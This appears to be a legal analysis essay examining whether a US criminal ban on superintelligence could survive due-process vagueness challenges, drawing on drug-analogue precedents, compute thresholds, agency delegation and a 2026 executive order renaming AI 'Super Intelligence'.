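Under the constitutional guarantee of due process, US courts will not enforce a criminal law that is too vague for ordinary people to know what it forbids, or that lets officials enforce it arbitrarily. The sponsors of the Sanders–Casar bill compare its 20-year maximum sentence to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Courts examine a law with such penalties more strictly than a business regulation backed by fines.

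*Johnson v. United States* (2015) shows how a definition based on risk can fail. Federal law imposed at least 15 years in prison on certain armed offenders with three earlier convictions for violent felonies, a category that included any crime that presented "a serious potential risk of physical injury". Judges had to imagine how someone ordinarily commits the crime and estimate how dangerous that imagined case would be. The Supreme Court struck the clause down, but said it did not doubt laws that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to what a defendant actually did.

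A court trying an AI developer would have a real model to consider, which helps the prosecution. But to decide whether the model could disempower humanity, the court would have to imagine the attack and the response of governments, armies and other AI systems, an exercise uncomfortably like the one in *Johnson*. The comparison with humans is difficult for a different reason, which is that nobody has a list of domains. A system might exceed people in most domains if medicine counts as one, but not if every medical specialty counts separately.

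### The law on drug analogues

Drug law offers a closer precedent because it covers substances that nobody has made yet. In the 1980s, chemists changed a few atoms in banned drugs to make new ones that were not on the government's lists. Congress responded in 1986 with a law on "analogues". Most courts read the law as requiring an analogue to meet two conditions. Its chemical structure must be substantially similar to that of a listed drug, and it must have a substantially similar or greater effect on the nervous system, or the seller must claim or intend that it does. The law treats an analogue meant for human consumption as a banned drug.

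Stephen McFadden sold "bath salts" that contained such substances, in packets labelled "not for human consumption". In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors must prove either that he knew federal drug law controlled the substance, even if he didn't know what it was, or that he knew which substance it was, even if he didn't know that the law treated it as an analogue. The Court added that requiring knowledge reduces worries about vagueness.

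The law has not worked in every case. In 1992 a federal judge in Colorado found it too vague to apply to a drug called AET, because scientists disagreed about whether the drug's structure was substantially similar to that of a listed drug, and about how to decide. The experts who argued about whether Astra was AGI similarly had no agreed method for deciding.

Legislators could copy the analogue law by listing particular AI models that have shown a dangerous ability and banning any system with substantially similar or greater ability. This might work for hacking, where Astra could be listed, but not for superintelligence, because there is no example to list. Structural similarity would also help less than it does with drugs, because two AI models with the same design can have very different abilities.

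The knowledge requirement is also hard to apply to AI. A drug dealer usually knows what a drug does, but a developer may not know what its model can do until someone tests it. A company that avoided testing might then avoid guilt. US courts treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but prosecutors would have to prove that the ignorance was deliberate.

Strict liability would remove this difficulty, but it is hard to combine with long prison terms. In *Staples v. United States* (1994), the defendant faced up to ten years in prison for possessing a rifle that could fire automatically. The statute did not mention knowledge, but the Supreme Court held that prosecutors had to prove he knew what the rifle could do. The Court would probably read a 20-year offence the same way. A bill could reserve prison for people who knowingly break the ban, and use strict liability for fines and for what Sanders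 and Casar call the "corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolving a company.

Vagueness is much less of a problem for the pause. A developer can calculate beforehand whether a training run will exceed 10²⁵ operations, so it cannot plausibly claim it had no warning. A drafter who wants prison terms to survive a court challenge therefore has a reason to attach them to the compute limit, even though the limit describes the danger less well.

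### Who decides the cases the text leaves open

Legislators who can't specify exactly what to ban can give someone else the power to do so later. The Sanders–Casar bill would create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence to monitor frontier systems, supervise the removal of dangerous abilities and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. A department can respond to new systems faster than Congress, and developers could ask it in advance whether a project is legal. When business regulations have been challenged as vague, the Supreme Court has counted the chance to ask such questions in their favour.

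In *Touby v. United States* (1991), the Supreme Court upheld a law that lets the Attorney General temporarily ban a new drug to avoid an imminent hazard to public safety. Congress could similarly let the new department add dangerous abilities to the criminal ban. It would have to grant this power explicitly, because courts stopped deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes in 2024. The department's opinion about what "most domains" means would not bind a judge. The department's leaders would also answer to a president who might want to encourage the technology.

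An expert panel can be more independent, but its usefulness depends on its powers. The board of AI experts in the Sanders–Casar summary only advises the new agency. Under Britain's rule against abusive tax arrangements, by contrast, tax officials must ask for a panel's opinion before they use the rule, and courts must take that opinion into account. A similar panel for AI would need some members with no stake in AI companies, but many of the people who best understand frontier models work for those companies.

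The draft treaty relies mainly on a presumption that anyone who exceeds a limit without permission intends to build superintelligence. This works well between governments, because an inspector has to prove only the breach. It would not carry over directly to a US criminal trial, because a judge cannot tell a jury to presume what a defendant intended. Congress could get nearly the same result by making unauthorised training an offence, whatever the developer was trying to build.

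A review clause keeps a line up to date but doesn't help anyone draw the first one. S. 2938 lets the Secretary of Energy replace the limit of 10²⁶ operations by making a new rule, which takes effect only if Congress approves it. According to BillTrack50, the bill's programme would last seven years unless Congress renewed it. If training efficiency tripled every year, the compute needed for a given ability would fall over that period by a factor of:

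3⁷ = 2,187

An ability that needed 10²⁶ operations at the start would need fewer than 5 × 10²² at the end. If Congress approved no changes, the compute threshold would by then be about 2,000 times higher than the amount needed for that ability.

A temporary measure also needs a rule for when it ends. In March 2026 Sanders introduced a bill in the U.S. Senate to halt the construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law that safeguards the public from the dangers of AI. Such a bill does not need to define superintelligence, because officials can see whether someone is building a data centre. It still leaves a problem of definition, because people will disagree about whether a later law safeguards the public well enough to end the moratorium.

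### Executive Order 14434

While Congress was considering these definitions, President Donald Trump gave "superintelligence" another meaning. Executive Order 14434, which he signed on 29 September 2026, tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" wherever they would have written "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The order, printed in full in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, applies to websites, reports, letters and other documents that are not statutes.

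For now, the government's term "super intelligence" has the same legal meaning as "artificial intelligence". Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* gives the statutory definition of artificial intelligence as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for a set of human-defined objectives. The government's term therefore covers even a program that suggests films.

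The order also required the president's science adviser to propose a new legal definition within 60 days, by 28 November. The proposal must reflect the abilities of today's frontier systems and consider whether the new definition should modify, expand or replace the existing one. The law firm Arnold & Porter notes in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that the order doesn't specify whether the proposal will be made public, and that only Congress can change the statute. No text of the proposal was publicly known at the end of November.

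The order has no direct effect on the Sanders–Casar bill. If the bill became law, courts would use the bill's definition of "artificial superintelligence", and an executive order can't override a statute. The order has a larger effect on public debate. A week before he signed it, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would "only encourage superintelligence". Casar replied that experts were warning superintelligence could kill countless people. According to Common Dreams, Trump apparently did not know the word's established meaning. If so, he and Casar were arguing about different things.

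A new statute could turn this confusion into a legal problem. If Congress adopted a broad definition of "Super Intelligence", changed older laws to match, and then passed the ban, federal law would contain two nearly identical terms, one covering ordinary software and the other defining a crime. Guidance, contracts and licences would have to repeat the ban's definition wherever they used its term, and staff in the new department would have to describe harmless systems with almost the same word as forbidden ones.

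In late November Trump announced that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates what listed companies tell investors, would require companies to use the term "super intelligence". The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) notes that a binding rule would probably require a formal process and could be challenged on free-speech grounds. If both the rule and the ban took effect, a company would have to tell its investors that it develops super intelligence while its engineers faced prison for developing superintelligence. Its lawyers would argue that only the statutory definition counts, but they would then have to explain which of its systems "exceed" people in "most domains".
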